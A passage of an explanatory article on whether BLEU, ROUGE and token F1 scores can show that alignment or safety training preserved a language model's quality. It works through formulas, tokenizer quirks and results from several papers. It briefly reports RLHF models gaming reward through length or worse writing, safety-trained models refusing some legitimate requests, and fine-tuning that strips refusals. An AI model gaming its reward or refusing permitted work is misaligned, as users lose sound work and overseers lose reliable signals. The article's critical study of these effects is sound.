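# Can BLEU and ROUGE scores show that alignment training preserved a language model's quality?

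## What is being claimed and how the scores work

BLEU and ROUGE score machine-written text by counting the words and short phrases it shares with a reference text, traditionally one written by a person. Researchers in translation and summarization devised them in the early 2000s. The scores now also appear in papers on alignment training, which teaches a language model to follow instructions, match human preferences or avoid harm. In these papers, researchers compute BLEU or ROUGE on a test set before and after training a model to be more helpful or safer. When the score barely changes, they conclude that the model lost no quality.

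A steady score shows only that, over the test set as a whole, the new outputs overlap with the references about as much as the old ones did. Concluding that quality was preserved also requires assuming that word overlap reflects quality for outputs of this kind, that it still does after training that deliberately changes how the model writes, and that the test set covers the abilities the training might have damaged.

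### Alignment training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document, but it will follow a question with more questions as readily as with an answer.

The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) calls this imitation learning. The model picks up whatever the demonstrations have in common, including their length, layout and tone, and how they decline requests if any of them do.

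In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose between pairs of outputs, and developers train a reward model on these choices to predict which output a person would prefer. They then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce outputs with high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The training objective doesn't use reference texts. Training can amplify any trait that raters like, and length is the best-known example. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which people tended to prefer longer responses and RLHF seemed to optimize for length over quality.

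Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the same kind of preference pairs, without a separate reward model. Training widens the gap between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, each measured relative to the starting model. Because the data have the same origin, DPO can teach the model the same preferences, such as for long answers with headings and lists.

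Safety fine-tuning is defined mostly by the data used in these methods. Developers pair harmful requests with refusals or careful answers, or supply preference pairs in which the safer output is marked as preferred. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical sequence as supervised fine-tuning followed or replaced by RLHF or DPO. The trained model refuses some requests, including some legitimate ones, and uses warnings and hedged phrasing. A refusal shares few words with a reference that answers the question, whether the refusal was right or wrong.

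The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) discusses a "shallow alignment hypothesis", which holds that some alignment training changes refusals and response behavior more readily than knowledge and reasoning. The survey finds supporting evidence in selected models but rejects the stronger claim that only style changes. Even the weaker claim is a problem for using BLEU and ROUGE to judge quality, because they measure only wording, which would be the part of the output that changes most easily.

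### The alignment tax

Researchers call the performance that a model loses through alignment training its alignment tax, or safety tax. Sun and colleagues write it as a subtraction:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}; D_{\text{eval}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}}; D_{\text{eval}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ is the model before alignment training, $\theta_{\text{safe}}$ is the model after it, $D_{\text{eval}}$ is a suite of tests, and $\Phi$ is the score on that suite. A positive result is a loss and a negative one is a gain, which Askell and colleagues call an alignment bonus. The sign convention varies between papers. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which defines the tax for reasoning ability alone, treats a negative change from the base model as the tax.

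The formula doesn't specify $\Phi$ or $D_{\text{eval}}$, so a training method's tax depends on the metric and the evaluation suite. Sun and colleagues average scores on six benchmarks of truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness. If a paper uses ROUGE as $\Phi$, the tax is measured in ROUGE points, and "no tax" means no loss of overlap with the references. The "before" model also varies. In the formula it is a pretrained model, but Sun and colleagues start from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through alignment training by their developers. A tax measured from these models leaves out any quality lost in that earlier training.

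The idea of an alignment tax is older than the measurements, and it first concerned time and money more than test scores. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 page *aligning adds time* compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing resources, one building an aligned advanced AI and the other cutting every corner. It proposed that the aligned project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever is less. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *alignment tax*, Paul Christiano distinguished in a 2020 talk between efforts to get developers to bear the tax and efforts to reduce it.

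Askell and colleagues tested this worry by giving models a prompt containing 4,600 words of sample conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They ran the same evaluations with and without the prompt. On two tests of Python programming, the smaller models did worse with the prompt, while the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better. On Lambada, where a model must predict the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly at every size. The formatting of the Lambada questions affected scores much more than the prompt did, so a small measured loss can be smaller than the effect of an arbitrary choice in the test. Askell and colleagues also cautioned that results from a light intervention like a prompt are little evidence of how much heavier interventions would reduce performance.

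An alignment tax matters because it gives developers and customers a reason to choose less aligned models. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike separates lost performance from development costs and deployment delays, and argues that lost performance is the dangerous one in a competitive market. If an aligned model is worse at some capability, customers who care about that capability may move to a rival whose model is equally capable but less aligned. Leike thinks that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. LessWrong's *alignment tax* entry describes the extreme case, in which aligning a system destroys all its performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and none. *Alignment Pretraining*, a 2026 paper on adding synthetic data about AI to pretraining, notes that safety techniques are more likely to be adopted when they are easy to implement and reduce general capability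 only slightly. Researchers who propose a new method therefore have good reason to want a low tax figure, and overlap scores are an easy way to get one.

Leike suggests measuring the tax in a more tangible unit, the extra computation the aligned model needs at run time to match its performance before alignment training. If it must always write two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%. This is easy to convert into money. But checking that the model has reached its earlier performance requires a metric, so the choice of metric still matters.

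### BLEU, ROUGE and token F1

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to evaluate machine translation. It rests on n-grams, sequences of n consecutive words. For each n from 1 to 4, the precision $p_n$ is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in a reference. The count is clipped: an n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference, so that an output cannot score well by repeating a common word. BLEU then multiplies the geometric mean of the four precisions by a brevity penalty:

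$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ is the length of the reference, or of the reference closest in length if there are several. The brevity penalty keeps very short outputs made of words likely to match from scoring well on precision alone. BLEU has no corresponding penalty for long outputs, although extra words that match nothing lower the precisions. In the original design, the counts and lengths are totals over the whole test set. Researchers usually smooth the counts when scoring a single output, because it often has no matching 4-gram and one zero precision makes the whole product zero. Papers report BLEU on a scale from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

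ROUGE came two years later, from Chin-Yew Lin, for summarization. It is a family of scores, of which ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L matter most here. ROUGE-1 counts the single words that the output and the reference share, again with clipping. Call that count $m$, and let $c$ and $r$ be the two lengths as before:

$$P = \frac{m}{c}, \qquad R = \frac{m}{r}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the output that matches the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference that the output covers, and F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. ROUGE-L uses the same three formulas but replaces $m$ with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Word order therefore affects ROUGE-L but not ROUGE-1.

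The ROUGE software at first reported only recall, and later added precision and F1. The difference is easy to overlook in a results table, but it matters after alignment training. Adding words to an output never lowers its recall, but words that don't match the reference lower its precision. If a model has learned to write longer answers, its recall may rise while its F1 falls on the same outputs.

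Token-level F1, the usual score on question-answering tests such as SQuAD, is also an overlap metric. The scoring program lowercases both answers, removes punctuation and articles, and applies the ROUGE-1 formula for F1. If a question has several accepted answers, the program keeps the best match. When the answer is a name or a date, sharing its words is nearly the same as being correct. Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, likewise find word-matching scores most useful when outputs are short or must stay close to the reference. Two good paragraphs of advice, however, may share few words.

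All these scores rest on the assumption that an output more similar to the reference is a better output. This was reasonable for translation in 2002, because the source sentence determines most of the content and systems often failed in ways that also spoiled the wording. An open question to a chatbot determines much less of the answer's content. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) states that a high ROUGE score guarantees shared vocabulary but not an accurate summary.

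### How researchers check a metric

A meta-evaluation tests a metric, usually by comparing its scores with human judgments of the same texts. Most report a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Pearson's correlation measures how closely the metric scores and human ratings follow a straight line, and Spearman's does the same for their ranks. Kendall's is the share of item pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Zero means no relationship of the kind measured.

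When people choose between two outputs instead of rating them, researchers report pairwise agreement, the share of pairs in which the metric gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. Random guessing would reach 50%. (Without ties, agreement is $(1+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's correlation, so 50% agreement corresponds to zero correlation.) But even a simple rule can beat chance. Chang and colleagues took about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare the answers of two models, and tried a rule that always picks the longer answer. It agreed with the users 65.1% of the time, so a metric with 60% agreement on the same data would be better than chance but worse than choosing by length.

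The level of comparison matters at least as much as the choice of statistic. At the segment level, researchers compare metric and human scores for single outputs. At the system level, they average each model's scores over a whole test set and compare the averages. Averaging cancels much of the noise, so a metric can be poor at judging single outputs and still rank systems well. According to Oliva and colleagues, the original validations of both BLEU and ROUGE were at the system level, BLEU's partly on Chinese-to-English translation and ROUGE's on summaries from the 2001–2003 Document Understanding Conferences.

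A before-and-after comparison in an alignment paper is also at the system level, but it involves only two systems, one trained from the other, and the difference between them is small. A high correlation across a dozen separately built systems, some much better than others, is evidence about an easier task.

### False assurance and false alarm

An overlap score can be misleading in two ways. It can give false assurance by holding steady when quality has fallen. For example, a summary that reverses one fact may differ from a correct summary by a single word, so its score will hardly change. The score can also give a false alarm by falling when quality has held steady or improved, for example because the model now words the same correct answer differently or adds a useful explanation.

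Benchmarks can give much the same false assurance in research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, though the problem there is not specific to overlap scores. Unlearning benchmarks usually include a "retain set" of questions that the model should still answer well. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made small, benign changes to popular benchmarks, such as using queries that depended on both the removed and the retained material. Some models had lost much more of the knowledge they were meant to keep than the original benchmark had indicated, in areas that the standard questions did not test.

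The two errors harm different people. After a false assurance, users get a worse model, and other developers may copy the method because they believe it doesn't reduce quality. After a false alarm, a research group may abandon a safety method that did no harm. Both errors can occur in the same test set, when some outputs improve but move away from the wording of the references, others get worse while staying close to it, and the average score stays the same.

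## How alignment papers use overlap scores

Alignment researchers use overlap scores for three purposes. Some check whether a model can still do tasks it could do before alignment training, such as translation. Others use BLEU to measure the quality of a model's chat replies. Still others take a model that already has safety training, teach it a new task by a method meant to protect that training, and use ROUGE to check whether it learned the task. This evidence comes from individual papers, not a systematic count, so it doesn't show how common each use is.

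### Checking for losses on old tasks

A regression check compares a model's scores before and after alignment training on tasks the training did not target. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, included BLEU on French-to-English translation among its checks. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards* (2024) used ROUGE-L on SuperNI, a large collection of language tasks with written instructions.

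This use supports the fairly modest claim that the model still does these particular tasks about as well as before. Some SuperNI tasks require a label or a short phrase, and overlap is a good sign of a correct answer there. Others require longer text, for which overlap is a weaker sign. A single average over the whole collection does not separate the two kinds of task.

### Scoring chat replies against a preferred reply

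The claim is broader when researchers compute BLEU on the preference data itself. They usually use HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic researchers released in 2022. Each item contains a conversation, two possible next replies, and a label for the reply that a human annotator preferred. One part of the dataset concerns harmlessness and three concern helpfulness.

In *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) used HH-RLHF to test PRO, a method that trains a model directly on ranked replies. They measured human preference with a reward model and "text quality" with BLEU. The BLEU references were presumably the preferred replies, which they also used as the standard of comparison in their human evaluation.

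A preferred reply is a much weaker standard than a professional translation. The annotator only had to like it better than one alternative, and a good assistant could have answered in many other ways. *CLHA* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a related training method, gives an example in which a user asks how to make an omelet. The preferred reply only asks whether the user wants a typical omelet or something completely different. The rejected reply is a vague remark about omelet making as a physical and social activity. If the preferred reply were the reference, a clear recipe would get almost no credit. Fang and colleagues call such data noisy and exclude these replies from the supervised part of their training, but similar replies in the test set would still count as references.

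Both papers started from LLaMA-7B, a pretrained model from Meta. The table shows their BLEU scores after training on the original HH-RLHF data, with the reward model's score (out of 100) in the last column. Both papers include Chain of Hindsight, an earlier alignment method, for comparison.

| Model | Harmless | Helpful (base) | Helpful (online) | Helpful (rejection) | All BLEU | All reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
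| LLaMA-7B before training | 10.82 | 12.78 | 15.02 | 14.60 | 13.13 | 38.94 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 15.07 | 20.40 | 29.36 | 25.54 | 21.80 | 48.83 |
| Chain of Hindsight | 13.34 | 23.17 | 33.84 | 29.79 | 24.06 | 45.00 |
| PRO | 12.05 | 20.83 | 28.75 | 27.17 | 21.54 | 55.35 |
| CLHA | 13.63 | 20.36 | 28.94 | 27.11 | 21.85 | 57.72 |

Song and colleagues concluded that PRO gains reward "while maintaining considerable BLEU scores". Fang and colleagues went further, describing BLEU as a measure of fluency and relevance and taking CLHA's competitive scores to suggest that it "maintains the quality of responses" from supervised fine-tuning.

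CLHA's total BLEU is only 0.05 points above that of supervised fine-tuning, but its BLEU changed more on the individual parts. It fell by 1.44 points on harmlessness and by less on two of the helpfulness parts, and a rise of 1.57 points on the remaining part offset these losses. PRO had a larger change that its total doesn't show. On harmlessness, its BLEU is 3 points lower than that of supervised fine-tuning, a drop of a fifth, while its reward is 7 points higher. PRO may have learned better ways to decline harmful requests, in words that the references don't use, or it may have learned to get higher rewards with worse writing. BLEU can't distinguish between these explanations.

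Both papers treated a BLEU score near that of supervised fine-tuning as reassuring, but gave little weight to higher scores. Chain of Hindsight has the highest BLEU in the table but the lowest reward of any trained model, and Song and colleagues called its performance mediocre. When Fang and colleagues removed the step that filters noisy data, BLEU rose from 21.85 to 22.35 and reward fell from 57.72 to 55.48. They considered the removal harmful because of the lower reward and did not discuss the gain in BLEU.

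There is some evidence that BLEU can detect severe damage to a model's writing. PRO's training objective includes a supervised term, which Song and colleagues added to keep the model from raising its reward at the expense of its writing. Without this term, total BLEU dropped from 21.54 to 9.85, while reward fell only from 55.35 to 53.25. On harmlessness, BLEU fell from 12.05 to 6.94, while reward rose from 62.96 to 67.20. Drops this large could well mean that the text got worse. However, the supervised term trains the model to reproduce preferred replies, so removing it would reduce overlap with those replies even if the new ones were just as good.

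The test set is large, with about 8,500 conversations, 280 of which Fang and colleagues set aside for validation. Neither paper's results table gives error bars, so the variation between training runs is unknown. CLHA's figures for the earlier methods match those in the PRO paper exactly.

Both papers also include human judgments, but neither set of judgments covers the model that had only supervised fine-tuning. The claim that preference training left that model's quality intact therefore rests on BLEU and the reward model. Song and colleagues had three annotators compare PRO's replies with the preferred replies in the dataset. PRO won 22.5% of the comparisons, lost 21.25% and tied the rest. The percentages suggest 20 conversations from each part of the dataset, which would mean 18 wins and 17 losses. That is a respectable result for a small model, but it hardly supports the paper's statement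 that humans significantly favored PRO. With GPT-4 as the judge, PRO won 55% and lost 41%. Fang and colleagues had five annotators compare CLHA with PRO on 300 items from each part, and CLHA came out ahead.

*DEFT* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents an addition to methods such as PRO and DPO. It selects the 5% of the preference data that seems most informative and steers the model toward words that are more common in preferred replies than in rejected ones. Because the original references might be unreasonable, Zhu and colleagues had ChatGPT refine them before computing BLEU and BARTScore, a metric that uses a language model to estimate how likely one text is given another.

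Having ChatGPT rewrite the references may well have removed some bad ones, but it also made ChatGPT's wording the standard for scoring every model. ChatGPT's replies scored 68.60 BLEU, while no other model in the main results exceeded 35.49. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that ChatGPT scored so high partly because it had produced the references. In the PRO paper, which used the original references, ChatGPT scored 22.56, less than a point above LLaMA-7B after supervised fine-tuning.

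The new references also change how much a model appears to gain from imitating ChatGPT. Both teams tried adding a ChatGPT reply to each training example and fine-tuning on the top-ranked reply:

| References | BLEU, original training data | BLEU, with ChatGPT replies added | Change in BLEU | Change in reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original (Song and colleagues) | 21.80 | 22.45 | +0.65 | +15.00 |
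| Refined by ChatGPT (Zhu and colleagues) | 16.30 | 34.06 | +17.76 | +16.18 |

The comparison is rough because Zhu and colleagues used a newer base model, Llama3-8B. But reward rose by similar amounts in the two papers, while BLEU hardly changed in one and doubled in the other. The most likely explanation is that much of the BLEU gain in the second row comes from the model's outputs becoming more like ChatGPT's.

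Zhu and colleagues used MT-Bench, rather than BLEU, to show that DEFT preserves general ability. MT-Bench is a set of 80 multi-turn questions in eight areas, which GPT-4 grades out of 10. Over three runs, DPO with DEFT averaged 7.53 and PRO with DEFT averaged 5.54. Their BLEU scores were only 1.34 points apart, at 35.49 and 34.15. MT-Bench covers mathematics, coding and reasoning as well as conversation, so it could detect differences that overlap scores on HH-RLHF would not show. Annotators also compared 500 pairs of replies without knowing which method had written each one. They called many of the pairs ties, but otherwise chose the DEFT versions more often than the originals.

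### Measuring what a model learns while its safety training stays in place

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model on their own data, which can weaken its refusals even when the data are harmless. Many researchers have proposed ways to prevent this. They need to show that the model stays safe and still learns the new task, and they often measure how well it learns the task with ROUGE, calling the score "utility". The score usually rises during this fine-tuning, so the relevant comparison is between the protected model and one that learned the same task by ordinary fine-tuning.

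Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. Their protective method therefore limits how much fine-tuning can change the probabilities of those tokens. They tested it on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with written summaries; SQL Create Context, where the model turns a question into a database query; and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, with standard deviations over three rounds:

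| Task and measure | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Protected fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | 25.5 ± 0.3 | 51.7 ± 0.5 | 50.1 ± 0.2 |
| SQL Create Context, ROUGE-1 | 14.9 ± 0.4 | 99.1 ± 0.2 | 98.5 ± 0.1 |
| GSM8K, accuracy (%) | 25.5 ± 0.2 | 41.7 ± 0.4 | 37.4 ± 0.3 |

After ordinary fine-tuning on SAMSum, the model gave harmful answers to 23.4% of harmful prompts, compared with 3.2% after protected fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues described the utility of the two versions as comparable. That seems fair for the tasks scored with ROUGE, where protection reduced the gain from fine-tuning by 6% on SAMSum and by under 1% on SQL. On GSM8K, the only task scored by correct answers, protection reduced the gain in accuracy by 27%, by far the largest relative loss. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that ROUGE missed something. On a second model, Gemma-1.1-7B-IT,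 the protected and ordinary versions scored within 0.6 points of each other on all three tasks.

ROUGE-1 is an odd choice for database queries. A query for employees over 30 and one for employees under 30 may differ only in the comparison sign (> or <). A widely used ROUGE program strips out such symbols before counting matching words, so it would give the wrong query a perfect score. Running the queries and comparing the results would be a more direct test.

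The scores before fine-tuning are also hard to interpret. Qi and colleagues observed that instruction training makes models assign high probability to stock openings such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the new training examples often go straight to the answer. These extra words lower the precision of an otherwise correct answer. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 14.9 on the SQL task and Gemma scored 88.0. The gap more plausibly comes from how the two models presented their queries than from one being six times better at writing them. Similarly, some of the rise on SAMSum from 25.5 to 51.7 probably comes from learning the format of the reference summaries.

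In the same paper, Qi and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-Chat additional safety training, teaching it to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. This is alignment training in the usual sense. They evaluated the result with AlpacaEval instead of ROUGE. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%, which they considered a marginal loss.

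Later papers, including *SC-LoRA* (2025), continued to use SAMSum to test utility. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it in *GradShield* to test a filter that removes training examples likely to damage a model's safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 SAMSum examples mixed with 100 harmful ones, and computed ROUGE F1 on 100 test conversations. The fine-tuned model failed to refuse 98% of harmful prompts without the filter and 1% with it. ROUGE was 0.53 in both cases, up from 0.34 before fine-tuning, and they concluded that the filter preserves utility.

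Another experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that ROUGE would have stayed high even if the filter had removed most of the useful data. They kept the training set at 1,000 examples but raised the harmful share from 10% to 90%, which cut the number of SAMSum examples from 900 to about 100. Without filtering, ROUGE was 0.52 with 10% harmful data and 0.51 with 90%. About 100 examples were apparently enough for the model to learn nearly everything that ROUGE measures on this task.

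Hu and colleagues also measured accuracy on four other tests, again with 100 cases each, so one percentage point is one answer. Compared with unfiltered training, the filter lowered accuracy by 1 to 3 points on news classification and two sets of science questions, and raised it by 4 points on GSM8K. Standard deviations across five training seeds are available only for a set of experiments with subtler harmful data, where they ranged from 0.005 to 0.011 for ROUGE.

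*ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that its method improves safety and utility together. The method repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make it safer, and weakens the parts of each task update that would make it less safe. The team tested four models on 500 examples per task, using ROUGE-L for SAMSum and accuracy for news classification, GSM8K and science questions. The main results have no error bars. ASCENT had the highest utility in every case, but sometimes by very little. On SAMSum with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 42.9 and the best competing method scored 42.7.

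The paper's headline gain in utility, "up to 20.3%", is a gain of 20.3 ROUGE-L points on SAMSum. Qwen3-30B, the largest of the four models, went from 26.5 to 46.8. Ordinary fine-tuning took it to 46.3, so ASCENT added half a point. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-30B had the lowest ROUGE-L of the four models but the highest accuracy on all three other tasks. Its low ROUGE-L was probably due to summaries that were the least like the references in length or style, which fine-tuning corrected, rather than to being the worst at summarizing chats.

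*SafeTuneBed* (2025), a toolkit for comparing methods of this kind, adds MT-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. These can detect damage to abilities unrelated to the new task, which ROUGE on SAMSum and accuracy on the other fine-tuning tasks are not designed to do.

*ASCENT* also has some evidence for ROUGE. In one experiment, the team added the safety adjustment to ordinary fine-tuning but left out the step that protects task learning. On Llama-3.1-8B, ROUGE-L on SAMSum fell by 2.9 points, and accuracy on the other three tasks fell by 3.0 to 3.4 points. On Qwen3-30B, ROUGE-L fell by 2.5 points and accuracy by 2.6 to 4.0. The adjustment's interference with task learning therefore showed up about as clearly in ROUGE-L as in accuracy. The conditions favored an overlap score, though, because every version of the model had just trained on summaries in the style of the references.

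## What the formulas and the statistics allow one to conclude

Suppose a model has to summarize a drug trial, and the reference summary is "the new drug did not reduce deaths in the trial". The table gives the scores of three possible outputs, all in lower case and without punctuation. The BLEU scores are sentence-level and unsmoothed.

| Output | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-1 F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
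| the new drug did reduce deaths in the trial | No | 66.9 | 0.947 |
| mortality was no lower among patients who took the medicine | Yes | 0 | 0.10 |
| the new drug did not reduce deaths in the trial but please ask your doctor before you change any medicine | Yes | 45.6 | 0.667 |

The false output lacks only the word "not". All nine of its words occur in the reference, as do 7 of its 8 two-word sequences, 5 of its 7 three-word sequences and 3 of its 6 four-word sequences. Because it is one word shorter than the reference, it also incurs a small brevity penalty:

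$$\text{BLEU} = e^{\,1 - 10/9} \left(\tfrac{9}{9} \cdot \tfrac{7}{8} \cdot \tfrac{5}{7} \cdot \tfrac{3}{6}\right)^{1/4} = 0.895 \times 0.748 = 0.669$$

Its ROUGE-1 precision is 9/9 and its recall is 9/10, which gives an F1 of 0.947. ROUGE-L is the same, since the nine words are in the right order.

The paraphrase shares only the word "the" with the reference, so its precision and recall are both 1/10. It shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so its BLEU is zero. Smoothing would raise the score a little, but it would still be far below 66.9.

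The output with the medical advice contains the whole reference, so its recall is perfect. But half of its 20 words match nothing in the reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 0.5. The four BLEU precisions are 10/20, 9/19, 8/18 and 7/17, and their geometric mean is 0.456.

Both metrics therefore give the highest score to the only false output. The example is constructed, so it shows that the formulas allow this but not how often it happens in real outputs.

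### Changes in quality and changes in style

The formula for ROUGE-1 F1 simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{c + r}$$

where $m$ is again the number of matching words, and $c$ and $r$ are the lengths of the output and the reference. If the references stay the same before and after training, the score can change only through $m$ and $c$. A worse summary may well have fewer matching words. So may an equally good one that uses synonyms, and $c$ depends on how much the model likes to write.

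A change in the average score $S$ is therefore a mixture, which one can write roughly as

$$\Delta S \approx \Delta S_{\text{quality}} + \Delta S_{\text{style}} + \text{noise}$$

Here style covers wording, length and format. The effects of quality and style can interact, so their sum only approximates $\Delta S$. A $\Delta S$ near zero is evidence of preserved quality only if the style term is also near zero and the losses of concern would make the quality term clearly negative. Alignment training makes the first condition unlikely, because much of its purpose is to change tone, length, layout and refusals.

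The metric can give false assurance because an error may lower the score only slightly. Leaving out "not" lowers the drug summary's ROUGE score by 5.3 points on a 100-point scale. If a model made an error like this in one output in ten and left the others unchanged, its average score would fall by only about half a point.

A change in style can also offset a real loss in the score. Suppose a model writes 60-word summaries, the references have 20 words, and 15 words match on average. F1 is then 30/80, or 0.375. After training, the model writes 30-word summaries with only 10 matching words, and F1 rises to 20/50, or 0.40. The score rises because the summaries are much shorter, even though they cover a third less of the reference. Recall would reveal the loss, since it falls from 0.75 to 0.50. ROUGE stands for "Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation" (Lin, 2004), yet many alignment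 papers report only F1. Reporting precision and recall separately would take one more column.

A false alarm arises when the style term is negative and quality is unchanged or better. Adding $k$ words that match nothing multiplies F1 by $(c+r)/(c+r+k)$. If the output and the reference both have 20 words, a ten-word warning lowers the score by a fifth. If both have 200 words, the same warning lowers it by about 2%. Adding warnings can thus lower scores sharply on a test with short answers and barely change them on a test with long ones, though users see the same warning in both cases.

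Length affects BLEU differently, because the brevity penalty depends only on the total lengths of the answers and the references. If training halves the length of some answers and lengthens others by the same total amount, the totals still match and there is no penalty.

Researchers can reduce the style term by asking both versions of the model for answers of the same length and layout. This doesn't correct for synonyms, and it tests the model under instructions that ordinary users may never give.

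### What the software counts

Before counting anything, a scoring program cleans the text and splits it into tokens. How it does this can affect the score as much as the formula does.

The most familiar ROUGE program in Python is the rouge-score package, which was downloaded more than a million times in one month, according to code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage*. The package's own page, Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, lists "text normalization" as a feature without explaining it. According to the source code, quoted in the programming notes *rouge-score*, the program replaces any non-alphanumeric character with a space. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score*, a reimplementation meant to imitate the package, does the same by default. In OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmeval.metrics.rouge*, adapted from Lightning AI's version, the program converts the text to lower case, replaces everything except the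 letters a to z and the digits with spaces, and splits the result at the spaces.

This is harmless in most English prose, but it erases the difference between the database queries mentioned earlier, for employees over 30 and under 30:

- `SELECT name FROM employees WHERE age > 30`
- `SELECT name FROM employees WHERE age < 30`

After cleaning, both queries consist of the same seven tokens: select, name, from, employees, where, age, 30, so ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L are all 1.0. The default cleaning also erases the difference between = and !=, and between 5 and −5. An answer written entirely in Japanese would have no tokens left and score zero. Researchers can supply their own tokenizer, but they have to know they need one. In the forum thread *Which tokenizer does "rouge" metric uses under the hood?*, a maintainer confirms that Hugging Face's popular evaluation library uses Google's code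 with its default tokenizer.

BLEU programs commonly count symbols as separate tokens. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses (written labels for signs), such as "HAMBURG1\*". One output scored 25.61 BLEU with the default tokenizer and 10.18 without tokenization. The default tokenizer had split off the asterisks, which made up three of the seven matching tokens.

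Chat models also use asterisks, since bold text is commonly marked with two on each side. Suppose a model reproduces the drug reference exactly but puts "not" in bold. The BLEU tokenizer adds four asterisks to the ten words, the precisions become 10/14, 7/13, 5/12 and 3/11, and BLEU drops from 100 to 45.7. Bolding "not" therefore lowers BLEU more than omitting it, which gave 66.9. Under the default ROUGE cleaning, the bold version still scores 1.0. A model that learns to use more formatting could thus appear to get worse under BLEU but not under ROUGE.

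Even in ordinary translation, the same output can receive different BLEU scores. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored one translation system's output in 12 language directions, varying only how the text was prepared. Switching between common preparation schemes changed BLEU by about 1.0 point on average and by up to 1.8, as much as the gains many papers report for a new method. For English to Finnish, the system scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Replacing rare words with a placeholder in both the output and the reference, an easy mistake, raised another Finnish score from 22.2 to 25.4.

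Post released SacreBLEU to standardize the settings and print a short record of them, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) calls it the gold standard for published scores. But *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers often left out SacreBLEU's record of settings and that some compared its scores with scores from other tools.

ROUGE has had similar problems. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications and found that most omitted details needed to reproduce their scores. Many had used nonstandard packages whose defects produced incorrect scores.

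This can happen with OpenMMLab's code, for example. ROUGE-L is based on the longest common subsequence, but the code uses a standard Python matching routine that first finds the longest unbroken run of shared words and then searches only on either side of it. Take the reference "last year profits rose sharply" and the output "profits then rose very sharply indeed last year". The longest common subsequence is the three words "profits rose sharply", which gives an F1 of 0.46. The routine matches "last year" first and then finds nothing more to match, which gives an F1 of 0.31.

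Google's package deliberately offers two versions of ROUGE-L, one that ignores line breaks and one that treats them as sentence boundaries. If alignment training teaches a model to write lists, its score may change under one version but not the other.

Many of these problems largely cancel out when researchers score both versions of a model with the same program and settings. They don't cancel out when a paper copies its baseline scores from another paper, or when the training changes a feature that a setting affects, such as bold text or line breaks.

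### What a test set can rule out

Suppose the metric measures quality perfectly. Whether a small test set can show that no quality was lost then depends only on statistics.

Papers often report "no significant drop" in a score. This means the data didn't provide strong evidence of a drop, which may be because there was none or because the test was too small to detect it. A test with few enough prompts would find no significant drop for almost any training method.

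How small is too small depends on how much the change in score varies from prompt to prompt. Assume that the standard deviation of these differences, $s$, is 0.15, or 15 ROUGE points. With $n$ prompts, the 95% confidence interval around the average change is then

$$\pm\, 1.96 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} = \pm\, 1.96 \times \frac{0.15}{\sqrt{100}} \approx \pm\, 0.029$$

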